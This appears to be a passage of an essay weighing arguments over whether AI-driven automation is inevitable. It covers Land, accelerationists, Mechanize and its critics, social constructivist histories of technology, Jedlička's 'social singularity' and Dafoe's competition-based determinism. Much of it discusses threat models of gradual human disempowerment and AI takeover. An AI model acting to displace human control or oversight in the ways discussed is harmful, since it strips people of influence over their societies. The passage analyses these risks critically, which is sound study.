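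It is also unclear why anyone should welcome what Land describes. He wrote that the process is nihilistic and has no conceivable meaning except its own growth, yet in "Teleoplexy" he also treats rising intelligence and capability as an improvement in some absolute sense. That is a value judgement, and he gives little reason to share it. Someone who admires intelligence may also care about the people it would replace. Land tended to treat such objections as the human species defending itself, but even if they are, they could still be right.

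Land was less certain about the outcome than his reputation suggests. He thought a large company, a state or an intelligence agency might get control of the process and abort it, perhaps to build a "friendly AI". This concession is encouraging for anyone who wants to prevent the future Land welcomed.

### Alexander's reply to Land

Alexander discussed this future in "Meditations on Moloch", published the same year as "Teleoplexy". Land called the forces that destroy anyone who ignores them "Gnon", roughly a reversed abbreviation of "Nature or Nature's God". Alexander treated Gnon and Moloch as two names for the same thing.

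By then Land belonged to a reactionary movement that opposed democracy. Some of its members hoped that a strict, traditional society could survive by obeying Gnon. Alexander replied that competition keeps making survival harder, so a society that gives up some freedom to survive this century will have to give up more in the next.

Alexander also disagreed with Land about values. He admitted that love, art and kindness have no cosmic importance, but he valued them and thought that was reason enough to fight for them. His proposed Gardener is more or less the "friendly AI" that Land feared. The two men agreed on much about how the world works, and even about what might stop the process, but Alexander wanted it stopped and Land wanted it to continue.

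### Acceleration for people's benefit

Left accelerationists wanted to separate technology from capitalism, as Marx had. In a 2013 manifesto, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek argued that capitalism had begun to hold technology back, and that the left should stop retreating into local protest and take over existing infrastructure for other purposes. They called on the left to build new intellectual institutions, reform the media and rebuild working-class power. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), they demanded full automation and a basic income.

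Land replied that only markets accelerate technology, so a plan to direct it would just slow it down. His position is close to Ellul's view that people can't keep one part of the technical system and discard the rest. Land's claim is too strong, because governments have produced a good deal of technology without waiting for a market, including the early internet. A weaker version is harder to answer, and Mackay and Avanessian accept it despite their sympathy for the left accelerationists. They concede that the left accelerationists need some incentive to replace profit, or they may end up with a bureaucracy maintaining what capitalism left behind.

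Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", began in 2022 among people in technology. Its founders wrote under pseudonyms and argued from physics that the universe favours forms of life that capture and use more energy. They wanted markets and AI to develop with as few restrictions as possible. Lyddon observes in *notes towards an accelerationist theology* that accelerationists are now more likely to cheer for Elon Musk than for new kinds of social relations.

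The investor Marc Andreessen shows how far this movement is from Land. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) he credited Land with the idea of a "techno-capital machine", then insisted that this machine works for people and may be the most pro-human thing there is. That is almost the reverse of what Land believed. Andreessen's version is true of much of the past two centuries, when markets and technology made most people far richer. Kulveit and colleagues would agree, and would add that this happened while the machine still needed people. (Not everyone in the movement makes the same promise. Its founders wrote in 2022 that they had no particular allegiance to biological life.)

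### Mechanize and the stream

The most direct recent argument that nobody can stop AI comes from Mechanize, a company trying to speed it up. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at the research group Epoch AI, founded the company in 2025. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'* quotes Besiroglu as wanting a fully automated economy as soon as possible. Fortune reports that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called him a traitor.

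Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which people can delay with barriers but can't stop from reaching the bottom. They never mention Land, and their reasoning is much plainer than his.

They first argue that people discover technologies in an order set by physics and economics, citing simultaneous inventions and similarities between isolated civilisations. They then consider cases where people seem to have held a technology back. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations because coal and gas worked about as well. Countries haven't given up nuclear weapons so easily, because those have no substitute. Countries can refuse human cloning, which looks like a better counterexample, because a clone takes decades to grow up and they lose little in the meantime. They conclude that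 people can delay or regulate a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, but can't forgo it.

They think full automation is such a technology. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms, so they expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them. They argue that this is good because it will bring material abundance, medical cures and perhaps an end to chronic pain, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for a job.

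Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* answered three weeks later. Drago named the view after John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved and who will be damned. He objects that the claim shrinks over the course of the essay he is answering. At first the claim is that humanity develops roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, but later it covers only technologies with a decisive advantage. If the only evidence that a technology has a decisive advantage is that nobody managed to stop it, no example could ever refute the claim.

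This is a fair warning, but Barnett and colleagues could avoid the problem by listing in advance which technologies they expect to be unstoppable. Their narrower claim is also much more plausible than the broad one, and it is enough for their argument about AI.

Drago's other main argument is that people can change which technology wins. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with coal. Governments subsidised it anyway, manufacturers learned to make it more cheaply as they made more of it, and now it competes on price. Drago thinks AI that helps workers could improve in the same way, because people will pay a lot to stay employable. He wants developers to build it soon, while ordinary people still have wages to spend on it. (Drago has a commercial interest too, since he co-founded a company to build such tools.)

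The solar example shows that subsidies can change the order in which technologies become competitive. But a solar panel only has to produce electricity as cheaply as coal does, while a worker with an AI assistant has to stay cheaper or better than the AI alone, which gets harder as the AI improves. Drago admits that his approach may not work on every task forever. It might still delay the replacement of workers by AI, which would be worthwhile.

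### From "it can't be stopped" to "it should be welcomed"

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that full automation is coming, it doesn't follow that people should welcome it. Everyone will die, but few people think this is a reason to die sooner. Welcoming automation requires a separate argument that the outcome is good.

Barnett and colleagues do treat this as a separate question, but they spend only two short paragraphs on the benefits and hardly mention the costs. Drago points out that Barnett had estimated the costs elsewhere. Earlier in 2025, Barnett guessed that there was about a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Barnett reasoned that land and energy would remain scarce while the number of artificial workers grew.

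Barnett doesn't expect people to starve, because they could live on investments, welfare payments, charity or help from their families, and a few might do jobs for which customers prefer a human. An economy that rich could afford to support everyone. Drago doubts that those in charge would keep doing so once they no longer needed ordinary people, and points to badly governed oil states. The evidence from oil states is too mixed to settle this, but if Barnett's forecast is right, how well most people live would depend almost entirely on who owns the wealth and whether they share it.

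In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit accuses the company's founders of finding clever justifications for what they already wanted to do. Barnett's reply there shows that they disagree about something more basic than forecasts. Barnett more or less accepts that gradual disempowerment could happen but doesn't see it as a catastrophe. Barnett thinks violent disempowerment would be bad, but that people handing over power peacefully, through legal and economic processes, would probably be good, or at least neutral.

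This relies heavily on consent, but people can consent to each step without consenting to the result. Hardin's herdsmen freely add their cattle and end up with a ruined pasture that none of them chose. An employer may automate because competitors have done so, and a worker may accept a redundancy payment because the job is going anyway. Neither has agreed that people should give up power for good, and children born afterwards wouldn't have agreed to any of the steps.

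Even if the outcome is fixed, people can still care how they reach it. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technological determinist, compares the countries that left the British Empire. All of them would probably have become independent anyway, but Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while India's independence came with a partition that displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. The reply accepts that the way a society produces things largely shapes how it treats people, and therefore warns about what governments will do when they no longer need their citizens' work.

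Barnett's strongest argument for hurrying is that faster progress in medicine could save billions of lives. Whether that justifies hurrying depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk from AI, which a rough calculation can illustrate. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. If advanced AI prevented every death from the day it arrived, a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean about 60 million more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than that, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Counting future generations, or the harm of permanent disempowerment, would lower that threshold.

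Barnett thinks a pause wouldn't meaningfully reduce the risk of a violent takeover. That could be true if nobody did anything useful during a year's pause, but it is much less likely if researchers and governments used the time well. The effect of a pause on that risk doesn't depend on whether full automation is inevitable. If it is, the cures are inevitable too, and a pause would change only when they come and how well prepared people are.

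### From "it can't be stopped" to "my joining makes no difference"

A programmer who is offered a job at such a company might think that full automation will happen anyway, so taking the job makes no difference. Barnett and colleagues can't use this argument, because they say people can either hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. If new employees made no difference, there would be no point in hiring them to speed up automation.

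Drago makes a related charge of inconsistency, that people who believe their cause is inevitable wouldn't need to do anything for it. Marx called the workers' revolution a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. The charge fails because people can sensibly try to speed up something they regard as certain. Marx wrote that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". But if Mechanize can take credit for making something happen sooner, it must also take some responsibility for the harm done by its coming sooner.

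The programmer could argue that somebody else would take the job and do it just as well. This is sometimes true, but Drago thinks it is rarely true of the best AI researchers, because there are so few of them. He cites reports that Meta offered one researcher $1 billion and then $1.5 billion, which a company wouldn't pay for someone it could easily replace. The salary may exaggerate the difference, since Meta may mainly want to keep the researcher away from its rivals, which would help Meta without speeding up the field as a whole. But someone who accepts an enormous salary for being exceptional can't easily claim that anyone could have done the work.

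Small effects also add up. If 1,000 people each bring full automation forward by half a day, each could truthfully say that half a day hardly matters, but together they bring it forward by about 16 months.

Even a person who is replaceable may have a reason to refuse. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and the work will go faster. Williams thought George could still reasonably refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Drago similarly compares blaming incentives to saying that one was only following orders.

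George at least had a good argument for taking the job, since he would have slowed the work down, whereas a programmer who joins Mechanize joins a company that wants to speed it up.

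## The charge of technological determinism

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that people discover technologies in an order set by physics and economics. Sociologists and historians had spent much of the 1980s attacking that kind of claim, which they called technological determinism. In their field, science and technology studies, "determinist" has been mostly an accusation ever since. In August 2026 Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences made the same accusation against theories of gradual disempowerment, in *Why do we need social singularity?*

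If the charge is fair, both the older critics and the recent AI writers have mistaken a long series of choices for a process that people can hardly stop.

### How sociologists turned against the idea

Ellul wrote about technique as a whole, while the newer social constructivist researchers each studied a particular machine and looked for moments when people could have built something else. They rejected the older philosophy's picture of technological change as empirically inadequate, and Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* gives Ellul's and Winner's main books as examples of that philosophy. The criticism was a little unfair to Winner, who had described drift as partly a choice.

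Their method came from sociologists of science, who had begun to explain true and false scientific beliefs by the same kinds of causes. Around 1900, for example, physicists accepted X-rays, and some also accepted N-rays, which don't exist. A sociologist who follows this rule can't explain the belief in X-rays by saying that X-rays are real, and has to look for social causes in both cases. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, proposed treating machines in a similar way, which rules out explaining a machine's success by saying that it worked better than its rivals.

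Some machines plainly work better than others, but what counts as "better" depends on what people want from a machine, and they may want different things.

### The bicycle

In the 1870s the usual bicycle was the high-wheeled Ordinary, or penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel took the rider further with each turn (about 4.1 metres for a wheel 1.3 metres across). The large front wheel made it fast, but the rider sat high above the road and could easily pitch over the handlebars.

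Pinch and Bijker's analysis starts with relevant social groups, sets of people who see an object the same way. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists bicycle producers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling. People can therefore affect a machine's history without using it.

Young men saw the Ordinary as a "Macho machine", good for sport and showing off, so the danger was part of its appeal. Women and older men saw an "Unsafe machine". Pinch and Bijker called this interpretive flexibility. It matters because each view suggested a different improvement. Riders who wanted speed had reason to ask for an even bigger front wheel, and those who wanted safety for a lower machine. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* explains that the puzzle is how people came to see one of these designs as "the bicycle" and gave up the others.

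Closure is the point at which such a disagreement ends. Sometimes a manufacturer just announces that the problem is solved, which Pinch and Bijker called rhetorical closure. For example, an advertisement for the Facile, a lower bicycle, promised "almost absolute safety".

The air-filled tyre won acceptance in another way. John Boyd Dunlop saw it as a way to reduce vibration, but racing cyclists didn't mind vibration, and many people found the tyre ugly and impractical. Racers wanted it once it proved faster. *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes, says the tyre succeeded as an answer to the "need for speed". By 1898 people took it for granted that a bicycle had low wheels, air tyres, a diamond-shaped frame and a chain driving the back wheel.

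This history is a problem for Ellul's claim that people effectively have no choice once one method is measurably the most efficient. For years cyclists disagreed about what to measure, and the Ordinary was the best machine by one standard and terrible by another.

But the case also counts against Pinch and Bijker's rule. Racers changed their minds because the air tyre was faster, and it would have been faster whatever anyone believed. Brey calls approaches that refuse to mention such facts "strong" social constructivism, and the bicycle seems to me better evidence for a milder version. Racers also had little choice, since anyone who refused the new tyre would lose to those who used it.

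### A milder version

In *Introductory essay*, which opens the second edition of a collection on the social shaping of technology, MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) divided technological determinism into a theory of society and a theory of technology. They thought the theory of society was partly true, because technology affects how people live together. Their example is the historian Lynn White's claim that the stirrup created feudalism. Stirrups let a rider fight from horseback without falling off, but mounted warriors needed expensive horses, armour and training, so society had to reorganise to support them.

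White's account may fit the Franks, but the Anglo-Saxons had stirrups before the Norman Conquest, and stirrups did not make them feudal. MacKenzie and Wajcman point to other conditions that feudalism needed, such as a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth. On this view, the stirrup was one cause among several.

They firmly rejected the second theory, that technology changes by its own logic. They agreed with Ellul that new technology comes mostly from modifying and combining what already exists. The jet engine, for instance, built on a long tradition of work on water and gas turbines. But they regarded existing technology as a resource that engineers can use in more than one way, so it doesn't determine what engineers will make next.

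MacKenzie and Wajcman also discussed the argument from simultaneous invention, which Barnett and colleagues would use a quarter of a century later. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked, "Given the boat and the steam engine, is not the steamboat inevitable?" MacKenzie and Wajcman replied that inventions that look the same often differ in important ways. This weakens the argument but doesn't remove the worry behind it, because two steamboats can differ in important ways and still both put sailing crews out of work.

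Critics also made the practical complaint that determinism makes people passive, because they ask how to adapt to technology instead of how to shape it. This is a good reason to be careful about spreading the idea, but it isn't evidence that the idea is false, since true claims can also discourage people.

### The people nobody consulted

Winner replied to the constructivists in "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty", an essay first published in 1991 and better known from a version of 1993. Brey summarises his four criticisms:

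1. Constructivists study how a technology comes about and neglect what it does to people afterwards.
2. They count the groups that helped to shape the technology, but overlook people whom the designers ignored or shut out.
3. They explain everything by what those groups did, and miss deeper cultural causes and any momentum that technology has of its own.
4. They avoid judging whether a technology is good or bad.

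An example from one of Winner's earlier essays illustrates the second criticism. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester and tomatoes tough enough to survive it. The machine suited large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. A sociologist could write a complete history of the design by interviewing the engineers, plant breeders and big growers, without interviewing any farmworkers.

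Brey thought most of the criticisms were accurate when Winner made them, but he thought three showed only that constructivists had chosen a narrow subject. Someone can explain how engineers designed a harvester without explaining what happened to the pickers. Constructivists later paid more attention to consequences, and *The Social Construction of Technology* adds ideas from political economy and the sociology of organisations to cover structural influences.

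Brey took the third criticism more seriously, because it concerns whether the explanations are adequate even on their own subject. It also matters most for AI. Suppose a sociologist studies ten firms that replaced their managers with software. At each firm, people argued over alternatives and could have decided otherwise, so the sociologist concludes that nothing was inevitable. But if another ten firms kept their managers and went bankrupt, the study has missed the main reason why all the surviving firms look alike. Studying the decision-makers doesn't reveal this kind of competition, which Allan Dafoe later made central to a defence of determinism.

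### The case against gradual scenarios

Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues construct their scenario by starting from the technology and working out what it will do to society, and that they say too little about how society will respond. Jedlička doesn't accuse them of thinking that machines have a will. Jedlička makes the same complaint about Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which smaller harms accumulate until society collapses.

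According to Jedlička, both scenarios contain only positive feedback, with no negative feedback to slow the process down, and they treat the public as "relatively static onlookers". The paper describes five kinds of social process that could change the course of events:

- Interpretation. People respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. A sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money.
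- Mobilisation. People with a shared grievance organise, and so do their opponents. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the industry, in conflict with "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence.
- Lock-in. Early decisions become expensive to reverse, even if they weren't the best ones.
- Divergence between political systems. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI may spread through them at different speeds and with different results.
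- Psychological resistance. In what psychologists call reactance, people who feel that they are losing a freedom become motivated to restore it. Someone whose AI assistant feels like a minder may start to ignore its advice.

These are plausible, but they don't all work against disempowerment. Lock-in is a kind of positive feedback. Jedlička's example is the Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over the distance between rails on new British railways. The Great Western Railway's broad gauge had done well in speed trials, but Parliament favoured the narrower gauge, which other companies had already used for far more track. Politics affected the design of Britain's railways but didn't decide whether they would be built. If a government comes to depend on AI systems in the same way, lock-in will make it harder for people to take back the work those systems do.

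Interpretation can also work in either direction. Kulveit and colleagues describe anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop learning skills because they expect AI to take them over. This works like the bank run, except that people give up training instead of withdrawing savings. Their account therefore includes a process driven by people's beliefs, but it speeds up the replacement of people.

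### Machine breakers

Jedlička's main historical evidence is that disruptive machines have often provoked revolts. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machinery in 1811 and 1812. Farm labourers in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, destroyed the threshing machines that were taking away their winter work. Jedlička says the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, but uses them to show that people seldom accept this kind of change quietly.

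The two revolts ended differently. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the textile machines stayed. It hanged 19 Swing rioters and transported hundreds to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in 1969 that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and that the Swing riots were the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century.

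The labourers probably did better because farmers had less to gain from the machines. A farmer who stopped employing people in winter still had to help pay for their poor relief, and needed them back at harvest. The labourers' success supports Jedlička's claim that resistance can change the path of a technology. It also supports Kulveit and colleagues, because the resistance worked where employers still needed the people resisting.

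### The social singularity

Jedlička's most original idea is the "social singularity". A technological singularity is a point at which AI advances so quickly that it transforms everything else. A social singularity is a sudden break in how society behaves, caused by people's *expectation* of such a point. It could therefore happen first, and might delay, redirect or prevent the technology.

For example, suppose most voters become convinced that AI will take their jobs within five years. They might elect a government that closes data centres, even if unemployment has not yet risen. The prediction would then have helped to make itself false. Brown and Duguid made a similar point about Joy's warnings in 2000, writing of "self-unfulfilling prophecies".

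Jedlička doesn't claim that such a break would necessarily help. People might ignore the warnings, or a government might crush a revolt and end up stronger. The term is also rather loose. Jedlička applies it to a response that goes beyond protest or delay and is powerful enough to redirect AI's development. By that definition we can recognise a social singularity only after it has changed something, so the concept describes a possibility but not its likelihood.

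Kulveit and colleagues are issuing a warning and presumably hope that people will act on it. A forecast of what will happen if nobody responds isn't deterministic merely because it leaves out the response.

### Normal technology and social technology

Jedlička's distrust of forecasts in which AI acts on a passive society also appears in two other recent positions. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They meant that people and institutions would control its spread, which would take decades, not that its effects would be small.

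Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and reorganising workplaces around them. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. The speed-up METR measured at Anthropic doesn't refute this argument, since it concerns how fast a company improves its models, not how fast hospitals or banks change.

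Gradual disempowerment is a theory about slow change, so slow adoption of AI doesn't refute it, though it would give people more time to respond. Electric motors spread slowly and still replaced steam engines almost completely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing part of people's work to be supervising and controlling AI, which is a better answer to the theory. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on this human oversight to lose to firms that don't.

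Which side is right probably depends on the industry. A hospital may gain from human supervision because patients can sue it for mistakes, while a trading firm may only lose time.

The other position, argued by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and others, treats AI as a "social technology". They compare large AI models to markets, bureaucracies and libraries, which let huge numbers of people use one another's knowledge. A price compresses much information about supply and demand into one number, and a language model compresses an enormous body of human writing. Both lose detail. A model trained to do well on average may do badly in rare situations, or for people who seldom appear in its training data, and there may be no sign of this.

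On this view, it is a mistake to think of AI as a new kind of agent. People have often spoken of markets and bureaucracies as if they also had intentions, and those systems could be monstrous to the people they harmed without intending anything. The view is close to Mumford's idea of the megamachine, and it draws attention to the people Winner thought the constructivists had overlooked.

Kulveit and colleagues could accept most of it, because their argument doesn't require AI systems to have wills either. They would ask what happens if a bureaucracy no longer needs officials, or a market no longer needs human buyers. The comparison with a library is also less helpful for AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, since a library doesn't decide what to do with its books.

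### Are people only onlookers?

Taken literally, Jedlička's claim that the scenario contains only positive feedback is wrong about Kulveit and colleagues. They consider whether states, markets and culture could keep one another in check. They describe revolution as a last resort that has made governments more responsive. They discuss "cultural antibodies", the understanding that societies gradually build up of dangers such as spam and online propaganda. They also propose encouraging cultural norms against AI that is too autonomous or not accountable enough.

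*Gradual Disempowerment* does not treat the outcome as fixed. It asks whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answers "Not necessarily." Its conclusion says that it is currently possible to intervene, which is hard to reconcile with strong determinism.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that the restraints weaken as AI advances. Unions lose bargaining power when employers can use AI instead of workers. Faster cultural change leaves less time to develop defences against harmful ideas, and states may use AI to influence opinion in ways that make it harder for people to organise. Protest also becomes much less effective once a government no longer needs human soldiers and police. In this scenario, people start with some influence over events and lose it. Jedlička notes the point about security forces but says that the paper treats conflict only peripherally,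 even though conflict is important to its argument about states.

A simple model shows how both sides could be partly right. Let *s* be the share of work that AI does. Suppose people's discontent is proportional to *s*, and their leverage is proportional to the share of work that still needs them, 1 − *s*. The pressure they can apply, discontent times leverage, is then proportional to *s*(1 − *s*). This product is 0.09 when AI does 10% of the work, rises to 0.25 at 50%, and falls back to 0.09 at 90%. Real leverage doesn't depend only on how much work people do, since a few dockers or power engineers can stop a whole economy. But if the model is roughly right, resistance would be strongest when AI does an intermediate share of the work.

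Kulveit and colleagues say much more about the beginning and end of the process than about this middle period, where Jedlička's objection still applies. They need to explain why people wouldn't use their leverage while they had it. Part of their answer is that wages may rise at first, but that would keep discontent low only if people judge by their present wages. If people act on what they expect, as Jedlička argues, they may resist much earlier.

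Hollywood's writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023, long before AI could do most of their work, and won a contract under which studios can't require them to use it. Because the studios still needed writers, the strike is good evidence that early resistance to AI can work, but weaker evidence about people whose employers can already do without them.

A narrower form of the objection about different political systems also survives. Kulveit and colleagues describe the eventual disempowerment as global and permanent, but a process that goes badly in one country might go better in another with stronger unions or courts. They reply that countries which hold back may become weaker than those that don't. Whether that is true depends on how severely countries compete, which neither paper measures.

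Jedlička's other historical examples are weak evidence against the scenario, because in all of them the economy and the army still depended on human labour. Jedlička comes close to admitting this, warning that societies have escaped earlier traps partly by luck and may not be so fortunate with AI that is cleverer than they are. Jedlička also accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted it. But Kulveit and colleagues have most reason to expect a revolt to fail if it comes late.

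## Competition between states and firms as the missing mechanism

The sociologists who attacked technological determinism mostly studied particular decisions, and found that people could have decided otherwise. Dafoe, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), accepted that such findings could be right but still defended a form of determinism. On this view, people can often choose between technologies, but competition between states and between firms limits which choices last.

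Dafoe's article is one of the few direct links between the older critics and the recent AI writers, because it discusses Ellul, Mumford and Winner and is cited by Kulveit and colleagues. Dafoe later founded a research centre on AI governance at Oxford. Dafoe (2022), a chapter on AI governance, has a section on "value erosion", the worry that competition wears away things people care about.

### Who uses the word "determinism"

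Dafoe studied how scholars used the term "technological determinism" by taking the 20 articles that Google Scholar ranked highest for it in each of three leading journals of science and technology studies. Of these 60 articles, 25 contained an explicit verdict on determinism, and 19 of those (76%) were critical.

The sample is small and comes from the field most hostile to technological determinism, and more than half of the articles contain no verdict on it. The sample still supports Dafoe's complaint that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss other people's claims. Dafoe preferred to treat determinism as a matter of degree. A theory is more deterministic the more weight it gives to technology's own momentum and to technology's effects on society. Researchers can then argue about how much weight the evidence supports.

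### Drivers and traffic jams

Dafoe replies to the social constructivists that both sides may be right, but about different scales. Drivers choose freely when to leave home and which road to take, yet traffic jams form at predictable times and places.

Suppose a road can carry 2,000 cars an hour and 2,500 drivers want to use it between eight and nine in the morning. At nine, 500 will still be waiting. A researcher who interviewed the drivers would learn that each had alternatives, such as leaving earlier or taking the train, but a traffic engineer could predict the queue without knowing anything about the drivers. Similarly, a historian may find that every factory that adopted a machine had a real choice, even though nearly all factories adopted one over the course of a century.

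A predictable pattern can sometimes be changed. When London began charging drivers to enter its centre in 2003, traffic into the zone fell by nearly a fifth. The city government achieved a reduction that no driver could have achieved alone. Dafoe's argument shows that free choices are compatible with a large pattern, but not whether people acting together could change it.

### Military-economic adaptationism

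Traffic jams have an obvious cause, which is limited space on the road. Dafoe proposed that the corresponding cause for technology is military and economic competition, and called the theory military-economic adaptationism. Like any theory of selection, it needs three conditions:

1. Societies differ in their technologies and institutions.
2. Some of these differences make a society richer or stronger in war.
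3. The methods of richer and stronger societies spread, because those societies conquer others, outgrow them or frighten them into copying.

If these conditions hold for long enough, societies move towards whatever brings wealth and military power, even if nobody likes the result. A society can refuse for a while, but refusing puts it at a disadvantage, which grows as competition becomes more severe. Where rivals are weak or far away, people have more freedom to choose.

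*Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) reviews a formula that helps to show what "severity" means. In a model of early warfare, a community of power *F* that attacks one of power *G* wins with probability *F*^*a* / (*F*^*a* + *G*^*a*). If the attacker is twice as strong, it wins 67% of the time when *a* is 1, 80% when *a* is 2 and 94% when *a* is 4. A weaker community with inefficient customs therefore often survives by luck when *a* is low, but rarely when it is high.

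Dafoe also described a more general theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which covers constructivist accounts too. Something always selects among the available designs, but it needn't be war or trade. For the bicycle, it was mostly what different groups of riders wanted.

Ellul and Mumford had already named competition as a cause. Ellul argued that a group which refuses an efficient method loses to one that adopts it, and that trade and colonial war had carried technique beyond Europe. In *Technics and Civilization* (1934), Mumford described armies as a model for mechanical industry. Louis XIV's 100,000 soldiers all needed uniforms, which created perhaps the first large demand for standardised goods. But Ellul also saw a deeper cause in technique itself, and Mumford saw one in the compulsion to extend control. In Dafoe's theory, competition alone can make technology look autonomous, because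 people who refuse it lose out.

This difference can be tested. If competition is the main cause, new technology should spread more slowly when states have less to fear from each other, which Ellul's theory does not predict. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over the past two hundred years, countries adopted technologies faster when power was spread among several states than when a few dominated. Changes in the concentration of power came before changes in the speed of adoption. Governments' policies to promote technology were also related to their concerns about rising competition.

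That is fairly good evidence for Dafoe, though the order of events doesn't rule out a third cause of both changes. The finding is also about how fast countries adopt technology, not whether the technology leaves their people better or worse off.

### The arithmetic of selection

Even a modest growth advantage can transform an industry if it lasts. Suppose firms run by AI produce 1% of an industry's output and firms run by people produce the rest. If the AI-run firms grow faster by *s* a year, the ratio of their output to that of the human-run firms grows as *e*^(*st*), where *t* is the number of years. The ratio starts at 1/99, so the AI-run firms reach half of all output when *e*^(*st*) equals 99, which takes about 4.6/*s* years.

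| Growth advantage *s* | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 230 | 460 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 18 |

An advantage of 0.1 means that the AI-run firms grow roughly 10 percentage points faster each year. At that rate, they would produce only about 9% of output after 23 years, which is half the time they would need to reach 50%. Anyone who judged the danger by market share would see little to worry about for a long time.

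The calculation makes three unrealistic assumptions: that the advantage stays constant, that no government regulates it away and that no firm copies another. If 5% of the remaining human-run firms also switched to AI each year, AI-run firms with an advantage of 0.1 would reach half the industry in about 9 years instead of 46. Imitation can therefore matter far more than the growth of the firms that started first.

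Regulation works in the opposite direction. Even without a ban, a tax that cancelled the extra growth would keep the shares where they were. The tax would have to cover every competitor, including foreign ones, or untaxed firms would replace the taxed ones. The advantage might also shrink by itself, for example if the remaining customers strongly prefer to deal with people.

Firms can lose market share while still growing. If the human-run firms grew by 2% a year, they would be two and a half times as large after 46 years, even though they had fallen to half of the industry. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment if it happened to people across the whole economy. They cite Beren Millidge's example of English landed aristocrats, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a very strong position. The aristocrats still owned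 their land, but other people's wealth grew faster.

The example answers part of the objection that people will be safe if they own the capital, because ownership protects their influence only if what they own grows about as fast as everything else. The example doesn't show that they will end up poor, since many English aristocrats are still rich.

Firms may already be selected for something other than human welfare. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Leggett, who argued in 2021 that corporations are far more effective than individual capitalists at earning a return, partly because their structure enforces a single purpose. Where the law is weak, a corporation may have a legal duty to harm people if its shareholders benefit. More competition doesn't necessarily help. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from the University of Chicago, describes a model in which each AI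 firm devotes a smaller share of its resources to safety as more firms enter.

### Which kinds of state survive

Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe applied similar reasoning to governments in "Anarchy as Architect" (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). "Anarchy" here means that no higher authority protects states from each other. MacInnes and co-authors write that under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." As Kulveit and colleagues summarise the article, competition strongly influences how far states support human flourishing. A technology that looks beneficial can therefore make people worse off if it gives an advantage to states that treat them unequally.

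Farming may be an example. The political scientist James C. Scott argued that grain suited early tax collectors because it grows above ground and ripens all at once, so officials could see and take it. A state that lived on grain could feed more soldiers than its foraging neighbours, even if its farmers were less healthy and less free than the foragers.

Other technologies have favoured states that shared power more widely. When large armies with cheap firearms decided wars, governments had reason to give ordinary men something to fight for. *Why we live in hierarchies* describes a theory that military technology determines the form of government. In this theory, monarchies tend to arise where the technology favours looters, such as people who fight on horseback, over producers.

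The argument about competition goes beyond implicit alignment. Even a government that treats its people well out of conviction might not last if its rivals spend on automated armies what it spends on its people. A constitution or a kind ruler would then protect people less than it seems to.

The historical evidence for this kind of selection is mixed. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, found that sovereign states with fixed territories had competitive advantages over other kinds of organisation in Europe. They could standardise weights and measures, for example, and their more rational economies made them better able to wage war. Sovereign states eventually replaced city-states and leagues of trading towns.

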